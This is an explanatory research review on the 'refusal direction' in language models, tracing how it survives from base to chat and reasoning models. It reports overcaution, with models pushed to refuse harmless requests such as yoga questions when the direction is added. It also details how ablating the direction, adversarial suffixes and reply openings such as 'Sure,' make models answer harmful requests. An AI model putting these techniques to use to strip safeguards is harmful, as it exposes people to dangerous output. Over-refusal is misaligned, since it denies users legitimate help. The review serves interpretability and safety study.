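# The refusal direction in base, chat and reasoning language models

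## What a refusal direction is, and how to test whether it survives training

Refusal is when an AI model declines a request, usually because its developers trained it to decline requests they consider harmful. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that refusal in many chatbots depends on one direction in the model's internal activations, the numbers a network computes between prompt and reply. They called it the refusal direction. Removing it made the models answer harmful requests, and adding more of it made them refuse harmless ones, such as a request to list the health benefits of yoga.

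Most of their experiments used finished chat models, although an appendix also covers base models. Developers now often train a model further after it has learned to refuse, mainly to improve its reasoning. Researchers cannot tell from a finished model alone whether the direction existed before safety training, or whether it will have the same effect after the next stage. To find out, they have to compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive points in training. These comparisons are easy to misread without knowing how the models were trained and what each test measures.

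### Base, chat and reasoning models

A base model has been trained only to predict text. A chat model is a base model that has been trained further to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. Much of this training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses, some of them refusals. Many developers add preference optimisation, which trains the model to produce responses more like those that raters prefer.

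A reasoning model writes working text, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. Developers can build a reasoning model in several ways, and the method determines what refusal behavior, if any, the model could have kept from earlier training.

One route is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used it to train a model called R1-Zero from a base model, without SFT. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, a program scored them for correctness and format, and training made the better-than-average ones more likely. The reward did not address harmful requests. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a high-school maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

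The better-known R1 started from the same base model but went through more stages of training: SFT on a few thousand conversational examples, a round of reinforcement learning, more SFT on about 800,000 examples, and a second round of reinforcement learning. Only the last round included a safety reward, which came from a scoring model that DeepSeek had trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

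R1 has 671 billion parameters, which makes it hard to study, so researchers often use its smaller distilled versions instead. In distillation, a student model learns from a stronger teacher model's text. DeepSeek made six students by SFT alone, on the same 800,000 examples. About 600,000 of these are reasoning problems, nearly all of them maths and code. The rest cover tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation, and DeepSeek lists no safety category among them. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, also found no documented safety training for the two distilled models they studied.

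DeepSeek sampled the reasoning examples from a checkpoint that had finished only the first round of reinforcement learning, before the safety reward had affected the teacher. Some refusals may still have reached the students through the general examples, which DeepSeek partly reused from the training data of its chat model, V3.

Five of the six students started from base models. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, started from a chat model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The 8-billion-parameter Llama student and Llama's own chat model were each trained from the same base model, so the student's refusals need not have anything to do with the chat model. A difference between their refusal directions does not show that reasoning training destroyed the chat model's direction, because the student never had it. *DeepSeek-R1* does not trace where the students' refusals come from, but they seem to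 be weaker. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that distillation lowered safety relative to the original model in every test, and recommends further safety training afterwards.

Other reasoning models were trained differently. According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, Qwen3-8B learned to reason by distillation from a much larger Qwen3 model, without the reinforcement learning stages used to train the larger model. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B did have explicit safety training, first by SFT to recall safety policies and reason over them in its chain of thought, and then by reinforcement learning with a judge model that took safety into account.

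### How to find the direction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one long vector for each token. This vector is the residual stream. Each layer reads it and adds two contributions, one from attention, which carries information between tokens, and one from a small network called an MLP, which works on each token separately:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

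Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so later layers can use what an early layer added unless another component cancels it. A direction in the residual stream can therefore carry information from some components to others.

To look for such a channel, Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful instructions from public collections and 128 harmless ones from a dataset called Alpaca. They ran a chat model on all of them and recorded the residual stream at the tokens just after the instruction. Chat models wrap each request in a template, and these last template tokens come right before the reply. At each layer and each of these tokens, the researchers averaged the activations for the harmful instructions, did the same for the harmless ones, and subtracted:

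refusal vector = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

This method is called difference in means. The resulting vector has a direction and a length, which is the distance between the two averages.

Every pairing of layer and token gives its own candidate, so a model with 32 layers and five such tokens gives 160. The researchers tried out each one on 32 more harmful and 32 more harmless instructions. To avoid generating full replies, they measured refusal by the probability that the reply would open with a typical refusal token, such as the "I" of "I cannot". They picked the candidate whose removal lowered refusal the most, as long as it passed three checks:

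- Adding it had to make refusal more likely than not on harmless instructions.
- Removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless instructions almost unchanged.
- It had to come from the first 80% of the layers. Close to the output, removing a direction might simply stop the model from producing the word "I".

The chosen layers were between about a quarter and just over three-quarters of the way through the networks. Harmful and harmless instructions differ in topic, vocabulary and much else, so a difference in means exists in any model. The selection step is needed because that difference counts as a refusal direction only if changing it changes refusal.

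The researchers changed it in two ways. Ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along the direction. If h is the activation and r is the direction scaled to length one, then

h′ = h − r(r·h)

Here r·h measures how much of h lies along r. The researchers removed this component at every layer and every token, so that no later part of the model could write it back. Addition adds the full refusal vector to the activations at all tokens, but only at the layer the vector came from.

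They ran both interventions on 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Unmodified, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from the JailbreakBench benchmark. Ablation reduced refusal in all 13 and led them to produce unsafe answers, while addition led them to refuse harmless requests. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, they measured the harmful compliance rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model answers. Many papers call this the attack success rate. Building the ablation permanently into the weights raised the rate for Qwen 7B from 7.0% to 79.2%. Llama-2 7B reached only 22.6% with its default system prompt, a set of standing instructions that includes safety guidelines, but 79.9% without it. Ablation had little effect on general abilities. In the largest model of each family,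 scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.5 points, though accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell a little.

Arditi and colleagues describe this as an existence proof and leave open what the direction means. It might represent refusal itself, or something like "harm" or "danger" that leads to refusal. Zhao and colleagues later separated a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction, and found that a model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has stopped it from refusing (summarised in *Minionese*, 2026).

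### What each test can show

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two directions. It is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular. Many studies start with it, and it takes little compute because it needs no generated text. A raw cosine is hard to interpret without a reference point. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a typical size for a model with 8 billion parameters, two random directions almost always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore far above chance, even though the two directions are still mostly different. Even if training leaves a direction unchanged, the measured cosine will usually be below 1, because each direction is estimated from a limited number of prompts. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), which compares base models with their post-trained versions layer by layer, also reports bootstrap cosines. A bootstrap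 re-estimates a direction from random resamples of the same data, which shows how far two estimates can differ when the model has not changed.

Two directions can also be similar without being interchangeable. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) used 213 sets of matched prompts and six models to compare refusals on safety grounds with refusals of questions the model cannot know the answer to. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from the activations. Probes trained to detect safety refusals were right 80% to 86% of the time on knowledge refusals, but probes trained on knowledge refusals were right only 58% to 63% of the time on safety refusals, not far above guessing.

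Conversely, two models can share a representation of refusal even when the cosine between their refusal directions is low. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) transfers refusal directions between models with different architectures, whose internal coordinates are not expected to match. The researchers fitted a rotation from one model's activations to the other's and applied it to the refusal direction. Ablating the rotated direction raised harmful compliance in every non-transformer model they tested, while ablating a random direction rotated the same way had much less effect. The raw cosine is more informative for two checkpoints of one model, because they start from the same coordinates. But long training could rotate the space, so a low cosine alone does not prove that the old representation is gone.

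Projecting an activation onto the refusal direction measures how much of the activation lies along it, and so whether the model is producing the refusal signal on a given prompt. Arditi and colleagues used projection to study an adversarial suffix, a string of apparent gibberish that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. In Qwen 1.8B, the refusal signal was strong for harmful requests, with or without a random suffix, but the adversarial suffix reduced it to about the level for harmless requests. The attention heads that normally produce the signal had shifted their attention from the request to the suffix.

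Projections and probes both show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. A probe might detect harmfulness well in a model that answers every harmful request.

Transfer tests directly measure whether a model uses a direction. In forward transfer, researchers take a direction from an earlier checkpoint and ablate or add it in a later one. If ablating the old direction stops the later model from refusing, then its refusals depend on something the earlier model already represented. In backward transfer, researchers apply a later checkpoint's direction to an earlier one. If adding a chat model's direction to its base model makes the base model refuse, then the base model already had a mechanism for turning that signal into a refusal. Both tests need a control, such as a random direction of equal length, because a large enough change in any direction can disturb a model.

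### Why ablation is the harsher test of transfer

The two kinds of forward transfer can give opposite results on the same pair of models. The reason is mostly geometry.

Suppose that the later model refuses by means of a new direction q, while researchers are testing an old direction r. Both have length one, and their cosine is c, so r·q = c. On a harmful request the later model produces a signal of strength s along its own direction, h = sq. Ablating the old direction gives

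h′ = sq − r(r·sq) = sq − scr

The later model reads its signal along q, so what counts is how much of h′ still lies along q:

q·h′ = s − sc² = s(1 − c²)

A fraction 1 − c² of the signal is left. Adding the old direction with strength a is a different matter, because it contributes a(r·q) = ac along the new one. The first loses its grip much faster than the second as the directions move apart:

| Cosine c | Signal left after ablating the old direction | Share of an added push that reaches the new direction |
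|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19% | 90% |
| 0.7 | 51% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 91% | 30% |

Researchers can also make up for a weak addition by adding a larger multiple of the old direction. If the cosine between the old and new directions is 0.3, an addition about 3.3 times as strong has the full effect along the new direction, though most of it points elsewhere and may damage the model's output. Ablation can't be strengthened this way, because once the old component is gone there is nothing more to remove. Since addition can succeed even when the two directions are mostly different, a successful ablation is much stronger evidence that the later model still depends on the old direction.

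This calculation is a simplification, because real networks are not linear and refusal probably behaves more like a threshold than a sliding scale. If a model needed only half of its usual signal to refuse, ablation would fail at a cosine of 0.7, which leaves 51% of the signal, and succeed at 0.75, which leaves 44%. A small change in cosine could therefore be mistaken for a complete change of mechanism.

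### More than one direction

A single chat model seems to have several refusal directions. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, help with crime, and requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular.

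Adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often that model refused. Its refusal rate rose to between 92% and 100% on prompts it should refuse, and to between 93% and 100% on benign ones. The style of the refusals varied by direction. With one, the model remarked on not being human, with another it made moral judgments, and with another it said briefly that it did not understand.

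Ablation depended much more on the choice of direction. On a common pool of harmful prompts that the models had refused, ablating a direction computed from one kind turned at most 14% of Gemma's refusals into answers, and under 5% for most directions. In Qwen 7B, the share ranged from 1% to 74%. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds turned 81% of refusals into answers in Gemma, 70% in Llama 3 8B and 87% in Qwen. A cosine of 0.4 to 0.6 would leave 64% to 84% of the signal after ablation, so the geometry roughly predicts the gap between the two interventions.

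Joad and colleagues looked for what the directions have in common using sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A small core of features recurred across all kinds of refusal, and a larger set was specific to particular topics or styles. The 11 directions look like different mixtures of the same features. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a related result for Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. An optimisation procedure found cones of up to five dimensions, regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal.

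The choice of prompts therefore matters when comparing checkpoints. Two studies that use different harmful requests may extract different mixtures, and that alone could explain some of the apparent change between checkpoints. For a fixed set of prompts, it is still reasonable to speak of "the" refusal direction as a summary of the shared core.

### Five accounts of what later training does

If a model that refuses by means of some direction is trained further, at least five things could happen. Training could leave the mechanism as it was (unchanged reuse), change how strongly the existing representation affects behaviour (reweighting), or replace that representation with a new one (rebuilding). The decision to refuse could move to another layer, token or stage of the response (relocation). Or the model could still compute the signal while something blocks it before it affects the answer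 (suppression).

| Account | Cosine of old and new directions | Ablating the old direction in the later model | Other evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged reuse | Close to 1 | Works as well as ablating the new one | Projections and the effect of addition stay the same |
| Reweighting | High | Stops most refusals | An equal push produces more refusal than before, or less |
| Rebuilding | Low | Hardly lowers refusal, while ablating the new one does | Probes may still read the old signal |
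| Relocation | Often low at the original layer and token | Fails at the original site, but may work across all layers and tokens | A direction from another site controls refusal |
| Suppression | Can stay high | Shows little, because the model rarely refuses | The signal is strong on harmful requests, and refusal returns once researchers remove the block |

Some of these are easy to confuse. Reweighting and suppression can both produce a model that detects harm but answers anyway. Reweighting makes the whole path from the harm signal to refusal less sensitive, so an intervention of the same strength produces less refusal wherever researchers apply it. Suppression should be more local, with either a point where the signal suddenly falls or a component that restores refusal when disabled. Researchers can also mistake relocation for rebuilding if they reuse the old layer and token position without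 searching again. This is a particular risk with reasoning models, because hundreds of chain-of-thought tokens may now separate the request from the answer.

Ablation is also a weak test for a model that rarely refuses. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) follows the open OLMo models through their training stages. It found that ablation had almost no effect on the base checkpoint, but that checkpoint rarely refused anyway. Addition and backward transfer are more informative in such cases.

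More than one of these accounts can be true at once. A training stage could strengthen an old direction and build a new one, in which case forward ablation would stop some refusals and leave others. Even a clear result does not always identify the cause. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* points out that OLMo's released checkpoints differ in training objectives, data and optimisation histories all at once. To attribute a change to one of these factors, researchers have to train the models themselves and vary one factor at a time.

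## Base models that already refuse: Gemma 2, Qwen 1.5 and LLaMA 1

Chat models are trained from base models, which have had no safety training. In an appendix, Arditi and colleagues looked for the refusal direction in base models to find out whether safety training creates it, or whether base models already have it and safety training connects it to refusal.

Arditi and colleagues ran four chat models and their base models on a sample of 128 harmful and harmless instructions. They ended each instruction with a line break, recorded the activations at that token, and measured their cosine similarity with the chat model's refusal direction. In the chat models, the similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones, and the base models showed much the same pattern. The team concluded that the direction exists before safety training, which then repurposes it for refusal. In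 related work, *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) reports that neurons tied to refusal in Qwen3 chat models already largely separate harmful prompts from harmless ones in the base checkpoints.

Neither result shows that base models use this information to refuse. A model that predicts text has to track whether a passage is about crime or cooking, because the two continue differently. The direction could track this difference in the base model and only later become linked to refusal. Ablating the direction could rule this out, but only if base models already refuse.

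### Refusals before chat training

Kissane and colleagues found in 2024 that base models refuse quite often. Arditi and colleagues had assumed that they don't, writing that a base model given a question is likely to produce another question instead of an answer. To test this, Kissane and colleagues compared three base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, each with a chat model trained from it. For LLaMA 1, the chat model was Vicuna 7B. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) later built on this work.

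Base models aren't trained to answer requests, so the prompt has to make clear that a reply comes next. To the researchers' surprise, the Qwen base model worked well with the template of its chat version, including the special markers. With its own chat template, the Gemma base model mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense. They got better results by changing the second speaker's name from "model" to "assistant" and putting a colon after each speaker's name. For LLaMA 1, they used Vicuna's template, which labels the two speakers in plain text. They left out Vicuna's system prompt, which describes a helpful and polite AI assistant, because it might have shown the base model how to behave.

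Each model received 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, and a reply counted as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of harmful requests but only 3% of harmless ones, while the chat models refused 90% and 3%. Many of the refusals from the Qwen and Gemma base models read like those of a chat model.

The 48% may be an underestimate, since base models phrase their refusals less predictably and the scoring could have missed some. Kissane and colleagues also warn against reading much into the exact figure, because small edits to the prompt can change a base model's output considerably. Qi and colleagues had already independently recorded such refusals in the base versions of Llama 2 7B and the first Gemma 7B.

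Kissane and colleagues added a test of the mechanism. They used 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions to compute one refusal direction in the base model and another in the chat model. They then tried both directions in the base model, using the same kinds of addition and ablation as Arditi and colleagues, but tuned the strength of the addition.

In Qwen and Gemma, adding either direction made the base models refuse over 88% of harmful requests. It also led them to refuse harmless requests. The replies differed slightly depending on which model the direction came from. Ablating either direction removed nearly all the refusals the base models produced on their own.

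The ablation result is more informative because it requires the two models' directions to overlap substantially. The main results include no figure for a random direction, so some of the effect could come from general disruption, but ablating a random direction would have to be very disruptive to remove almost every refusal. Kissane and colleagues concluded that chat training in these two models reinforces a mechanism that the base model already uses. This report calls that kind of change reweighting.

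That conclusion is slightly stronger than the test supports, because these ablations only applied the chat model's refusal direction to the base model. Reweighting also predicts that the base model's direction will control refusal in the chat model. Successful transfer one way does not guarantee it the other way, even though the cosine similarity is the same, because the chat model may produce a much stronger signal.

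Suppose the base and chat models' refusal directions have a cosine of 0.8. Ablating either one then leaves 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the signal along the other. If the base model's signal on a typical harmful request is 1.5 times the threshold for refusal, ablation reduces it to 0.54 times the threshold, and the model complies. If chat training has tripled the signal to 4.5 times the threshold, the same ablation leaves 1.62 times the threshold, and the chat model still refuses. Forward ablation, which removes the base model's direction from the chat model, is therefore the harder test, and the evidence for it is weaker. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* found that the base model's direction barely steers the chat model in Llama 3.1.

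### LLaMA 1 7B

The LLaMA 1 base model refused about half of the harmful requests, close to the average for all three models, but it did not fit the pattern of the other two. Its refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna's were long and moralistic. Many of the base model's other replies were poor, and sometimes it only repeated the instruction.

Adding a refusal direction still made the LLaMA base model refuse more harmful and harmless requests, whether the direction came from the base model itself or from Vicuna. With its own direction, however, the base model often refused by saying that it did not understand the request or could not carry it out. Kissane and colleagues call these "incompetent refusals".

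Ablating neither the LLaMA base model's refusal direction nor Vicuna's significantly changed how often the base model refused. In Vicuna, ablating its own direction eliminated refusals, but ablating the base model's direction did not.

The Vicuna result leaves open whether chat training kept LLaMA 1's refusal mechanism or rebuilt it, because the direction extracted from the base model did not control refusal even in the base model. Kissane and colleagues suggest that chat training changed the mechanism more drastically in LLaMA 1 than in the other two models. The result is consistent with rebuilding, since the old direction does not affect refusal in Vicuna and a new one does. To show rebuilding, researchers would first need to find a direction whose ablation stops the LLaMA base model from refusing, and then show that ablating it in Vicuna has no effect.

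Adding Vicuna's refusal signal to the base model made it refuse, which suggests that at least part of the mechanism that turns this signal into refusals existed before chat training. A successful ablation would have been stronger evidence.

Kissane and colleagues offer three possible reasons why ablation failed. Refusal in the LLaMA base model may depend on more than one direction. The model may be too weak for the method to work well, although size alone can't be the reason, since the Qwen model has less than a tenth as many parameters. Or LLaMA 1 may have a separate direction for incompetent refusals, which researchers would have to extract from different prompts.

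### Refusals that claim incompetence

Work on chat models somewhat supports the idea of a separate direction. Son and colleagues found that the directions for knowledge refusals and safety refusals overlap heavily, but not completely. A request for someone's phone number, for example, calls for a knowledge refusal if the person is fictional and a safety refusal if the person is real and the number private.

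The researchers looked at which words became more likely under the shared part and under the difference between the two directions. They report results for a Llama 3 8B model they had tuned to give both kinds of refusal. The shared part made words such as "sorry" and "regret" more likely and "yes" and "sure" less likely. The difference between the directions related to the reason for refusing. One end raised the likelihood of words such as "presently", which suit a reply about missing information, and the other raised the likelihood of "legal", "illegal" and "privacy".

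The shared component was already strong in the early and middle layers, while the component specific to knowledge refusals stayed close to zero until the last few layers. Son and colleagues describe the model as first committing to refusing and then specifying the reason. In one example, adding only the knowledge-specific component produced a refusal more about uncertainty, and adding the safety-specific component produced one more about harm.

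If LLaMA 1 works in a similar way, its base model might have the first stage but lack the safety reasons that chat training supplies later. Adding a refusal direction would then make it decline and give the kind of reason most common in its training text. Kissane and colleagues' best guess is similar. They suggest base models refuse so much because the internet is full of people apologising that they can't help and don't know how.

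This would also explain the failed ablations. At the peak cosines that Son and colleagues measured, 0.70 to 0.79, ablating one direction would leave between 37% and 51% of a signal along the other. If the LLaMA base model's refusals depended mostly on something like a knowledge direction, while the direction found from harmful and harmless prompts was closer to a safety direction, ablating the latter might leave enough of the signal for the model to keep refusing.

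This explanation is tentative for two reasons. Son and colleagues studied only instruction-tuned models, some of which they had trained further, so their results do not establish that base models have the same two stages. The stated reason for a refusal is also not necessarily its cause. If the LLaMA base model refused only because a task was beyond its ability, it should have refused many harmless requests too, but the three base models refused only 3% of these on average. Harmfulness probably helps trigger the refusal, even when the stated reason is inability.

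### Did the base models learn refusal from chatbots?

Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 finished training after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so their pretraining data may contain ChatGPT's refusals, copied from the web. If so, these base models were trained on examples of refusal even before chat training, and it would be unsurprising to find the same refusal direction before and after it.

The objection also covers chat-like data that developers add on purpose. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), on the first generation of Qwen models, says that pretraining included high-quality instruction data. Qwen 2's developers did the same and also used earlier Qwen models to write some of the pretraining text. Qwen 1.5 came between these two generations, and the exact contents of its pretraining data are not public. But instruction data would explain why its base model handled a chat template so easily.

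Gemma 2's developers filtered the pretraining data to reduce unsafe text. This could encourage refusal even without any chatbot transcripts in the data. If a filter removes many passages in which someone goes along with a harmful request, refusals make up a larger share of the remaining replies.

The best-documented case is a newer model, the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3. Its paper, *Olmo 3* (2025), lists everything in the 100 billion tokens used for midtraining, a late stage in the training of the base model. About 1.1% came from the SFT data for an earlier chat model, Tülu 3. Another 5% came from Flan, a collection of instruction tasks, and about 8% was synthetic text about reasoning, much of it written by reasoning models. The developers included this material to prepare the base model for later training. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), the SFT data contained a safety portion, along with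 prompts designed to stop the model from refusing too much. The Olmo 3 base model has therefore had some of the training that normally separates a chat model from a base model.

Small amounts of such data can have a large effect. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two training runs from the same checkpoint that differed only in whether 7% of the data in the final phase was instruction data. The run with instruction data scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. MMLU does not test refusal, but other developers have used pretraining data to make models safer. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), researchers rewrote harmful web pages as dialogues in which an assistant declines a request and explains why. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), an ordinary base model had a harmful compliance rate of 9.9% before any fine-tuning, compared with 2.9% and 1.0% for two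 versions that learned from safety reflections during pretraining. These results show that pretraining data can make a base model safer, but they do not prove that it is why Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 refuse.

LLaMA 1 is the main counterexample to the idea that base models learn to refuse from ChatGPT outputs in their training data. *LLaMA* (2023) reports that two-thirds of the model's training data came from web crawls made between 2017 and 2020, and that its copies of Wikipedia date from June to August 2022. The model can't have learned to refuse from ChatGPT, yet it refused about half of the harmful requests. The Llama 2 7B base model that Qi and colleagues tested also had a data cutoff of September 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

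In response to the objection, Kissane and colleagues also tried Pythia 12B, which was trained on a public dataset called the Pile. *Dated Data* (2024) traces the Pile's web pages to crawls from 2013 to 2020 and its copy of Wikipedia to March 2020. With a plain template that labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant", Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests, although much of its output was nonsense. With Vicuna's system prompt in front, it refused all of them, often by claiming incompetence. This doesn't show that Pythia recognised harm, because Kissane and colleagues give no figure for harmless requests, and it may have refused everything under that prompt.

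Still, the jump from 13% to 100% is some evidence of where these refusals come from. A base model predicts what the speaker in a text would say next. If the prompt introduces the speaker as a polite assistant, a refusal is a plausible reply to a criminal request, because polite assistants in ordinary writing refuse such requests. One reader of the work remarked that a base model would probably expect a "henchman" to have fewer scruples. On this view, a base model could learn to refuse from novels, forums and customer service pages, without training on any chatbot conversations.

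LLaMA 1 and Pythia show that base models can refuse without training on ChatGPT output, but not that the shared refusal direction would exist without it. Ablation transferred from chat model to base model only in Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, whose pretraining data may include ChatGPT output. It failed to transfer in LLaMA 1, the only one of the three whose data certainly has none. This is what one would expect if base models learn a loose tendency to refuse from ordinary text and the chat-style mechanism from chatbot text.

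With only three models, other explanations fit the results equally well. LLaMA 1 is older and less capable than the other two, and its chat version came from a different training process. A better test would be to train two copies of a base model, one with chatbot text and one without, give both the same chat training, and then ablate each direction in each model.

### How the first words of a reply affect refusal

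*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind on reasoning. It studies how the first few tokens of a reply affect what a base model writes next. In Olmo 3's midtraining data, 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces begin with "Okay". The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of the data and retrained the model. "Chicken" became a cue for careful reasoning only because of where it appeared in the training text. When the researchers started the model's replies with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Chicken", it solved 37.2% of the problems in a maths benchmark, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data.

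They tested how different openings to a reply affect refusal, but they did not edit the data on refusal. They used the Olmo 3 7B base model and XSTest, a benchmark with 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that sound similar, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. They put each prompt into a plain user-and-assistant template, supplied the first tokens of the reply, and had the model complete it eight times. A separate model judged whether each reply was a refusal and whether it was harmful.

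| Opening supplied to the model | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Harmful replies to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 5.5% | 27.3% |
| "I'm sorry" | 99.4% | 89.1% | 0.1% |
| "Sure," | 17.7% | 3.6% | 56.5% |
| "Okay," straight after the speaker label | 38.3% | 9.2% | 42.4% |
| "Okay" after a full stop and a blank line | 81.9% | 4.2% | 0.2% |

The model refused 56% of unsafe prompts when given no opening, close to the average Kissane and colleagues found for older models. An opening of a word or two could change this rate to almost anything between 18% and 99%.

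Starting the reply with "I'm sorry" made the model refuse safe prompts nearly as often as unsafe ones. A refusal naturally follows an apology, whatever the request was. Refusals alone are therefore an unreliable measure of how well base models recognise harm. A model may recognise harm when it generates its first words, and the request may then have little influence on the rest of the reply.

More strangely, putting a full stop and a blank line before "Okay" more than doubled the refusal rate on unsafe prompts and almost eliminated harmful replies. Removing the comma made hardly any difference. Wang and colleagues had found the blank-line version while looking for cues that improve maths performance. With it, the model tended to restate the request and reason through it before responding, and it often identified an unsafe request as illegal or dangerous. Replies averaged about 600 tokens,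 compared with 140 for the version without the blank line, where the model tended to answer straight away.

The researchers also compared the model's activations with activations from its training documents. After "I'm sorry", the model's activations became more similar to those from documents containing refusals. At the blank-line "Okay", the closest matches were all reasoning traces. For this comparison, the researchers had collected 1,800 documents from Olmo 3's pretraining and midtraining sources with paragraphs that began "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI". So this base model's training data contains chatbot-style refusals, which is the assumption behind the objection to recent base models.

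The effect of each cue depends on the model. In the base versions of Qwen3 4B and 14B, "Sure" and "I'm sorry" worked much as they did in Olmo, but the blank-line "Okay" made the models refuse fewer unsafe prompts. This fits the idea that cues get their effects from the training data, but without an experiment that edits that data, the evidence for refusal is only correlational.

These results also change what a rise in refusals after chat training can mean. A model's overall refusal rate is an average over the openings it might write:

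refusal rate = sum over openings of (probability of the opening × refusal rate after that opening)

Training can raise this total by making the model refuse more often after a given opening, or by making the openings that tend to lead to refusal more common. As a rough illustration with the Olmo figures, a model that began half of its replies to unsafe prompts with "I'm sorry" and the other half with "Sure," would refuse about 59% of them. If training changed the split to 90% and 10%, the model would refuse about 91%, even if it continued each opening just as before. This increase is almost as large as the gap between base and chat models that Kissane and colleagues measured.

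Such a change would be a form of reweighting, and it might leave the refusal direction unchanged. Wang and colleagues did not measure the refusal direction, so it is unclear whether their cues work by strengthening it or in some other way. Researchers could test this by giving a base model and its chat version the same opening and comparing how strongly each activates the direction. Without that control, a difference between the two models could come from their different opening words.

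## Llama 3.1: a base-model direction that barely steers the chat model

Kissane and colleagues mostly tested chat models' refusal directions in base models. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues instead applied base models' refusal directions to chat models, to see whether those directions still control refusal after chat training. In Llama 3.1 8B, the base model's direction hardly controls the chat model's refusals.

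They compared Meta's base model with two models trained separately from it. One is Meta's chat model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The other, which they call the SFT model, comes from the Allen Institute for AI and has only been through supervised fine-tuning on the Tülu 3 data, so it is not an earlier stage of Instruct.

The team extracted the directions using 128 harmful instructions from AdvBench and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca. Like Arditi and colleagues, they tried every layer and token position and kept the most effective candidate. They then ablated each direction on 100 new harmful requests and added it on 100 new harmless ones. They identified refusals by their opening phrases, as Kissane and colleagues had.

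| Model tested | Direction used | Harmful requests refused after ablation | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 21% | 1% |
| Base | Its own | 17% | 59% |
| SFT | None | 99% | 1% |
| SFT | Its own | 79% | 100% |
| SFT | Base | 99% | 85% |
| Instruct | None | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct | Its own | 1% | 100% |
| Instruct | SFT | 36% | 98% |
| Instruct | Base | 95% | 8% |

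Ablating Instruct's own direction eliminated almost all of its refusals. Ablating the base model's direction changed the outcome by three requests in 100, which could easily be chance, and adding it to Instruct had little effect. The base direction also had very low cosine similarity with each of the other two. Du and colleagues concluded that post-training changes the refusal direction, and that the base model's direction has limited use afterwards.

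As with LLaMA 1, the failed transfer can't show that training replaced the old refusal mechanism with a new one, though that would explain it. Ablating the base direction in the base model only reduced refusals from 21% to 17%, so there is little evidence that the base model's refusals depended on that direction.

The SFT model is also poorly suited to testing ablation, because removing its own direction still left it refusing 79% of harmful requests. Oddly, removing the same direction from Instruct cut refusals from 98% to 36%. The SFT model may have several refusal directions, or its refusal signal may be so far above the threshold that losing most of it makes little difference, but nobody has tested either idea on this model.

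Two developers trained these chat models from the same base with different data, but one model's direction controls much of the other's refusal. Both models may have drawn on a representation in the base model that the base direction failed to capture. Or they may have learned to write similar refusals, which could make their directions similar even without a shared origin in the base model.

Separate evidence suggests that safety-trained models inherit something from their base models. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used the same safety training to make two models from each of 75 small base models. They recorded how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. These rates correlated at 0.984 between models trained from the same base model, and at 0.811 between models whose base models differed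 only in the random seed used in pretraining. Which jailbreaks work therefore depends partly on the particular base model, although this comparison of behaviour does not show what the models inherit.

### The truthfulness direction transfers almost unchanged

Du and colleagues ran a parallel experiment on truthfulness. They gave the models simple statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. The resulting directions were very similar across the base, SFT and Instruct models, which makes the refusal result more striking.

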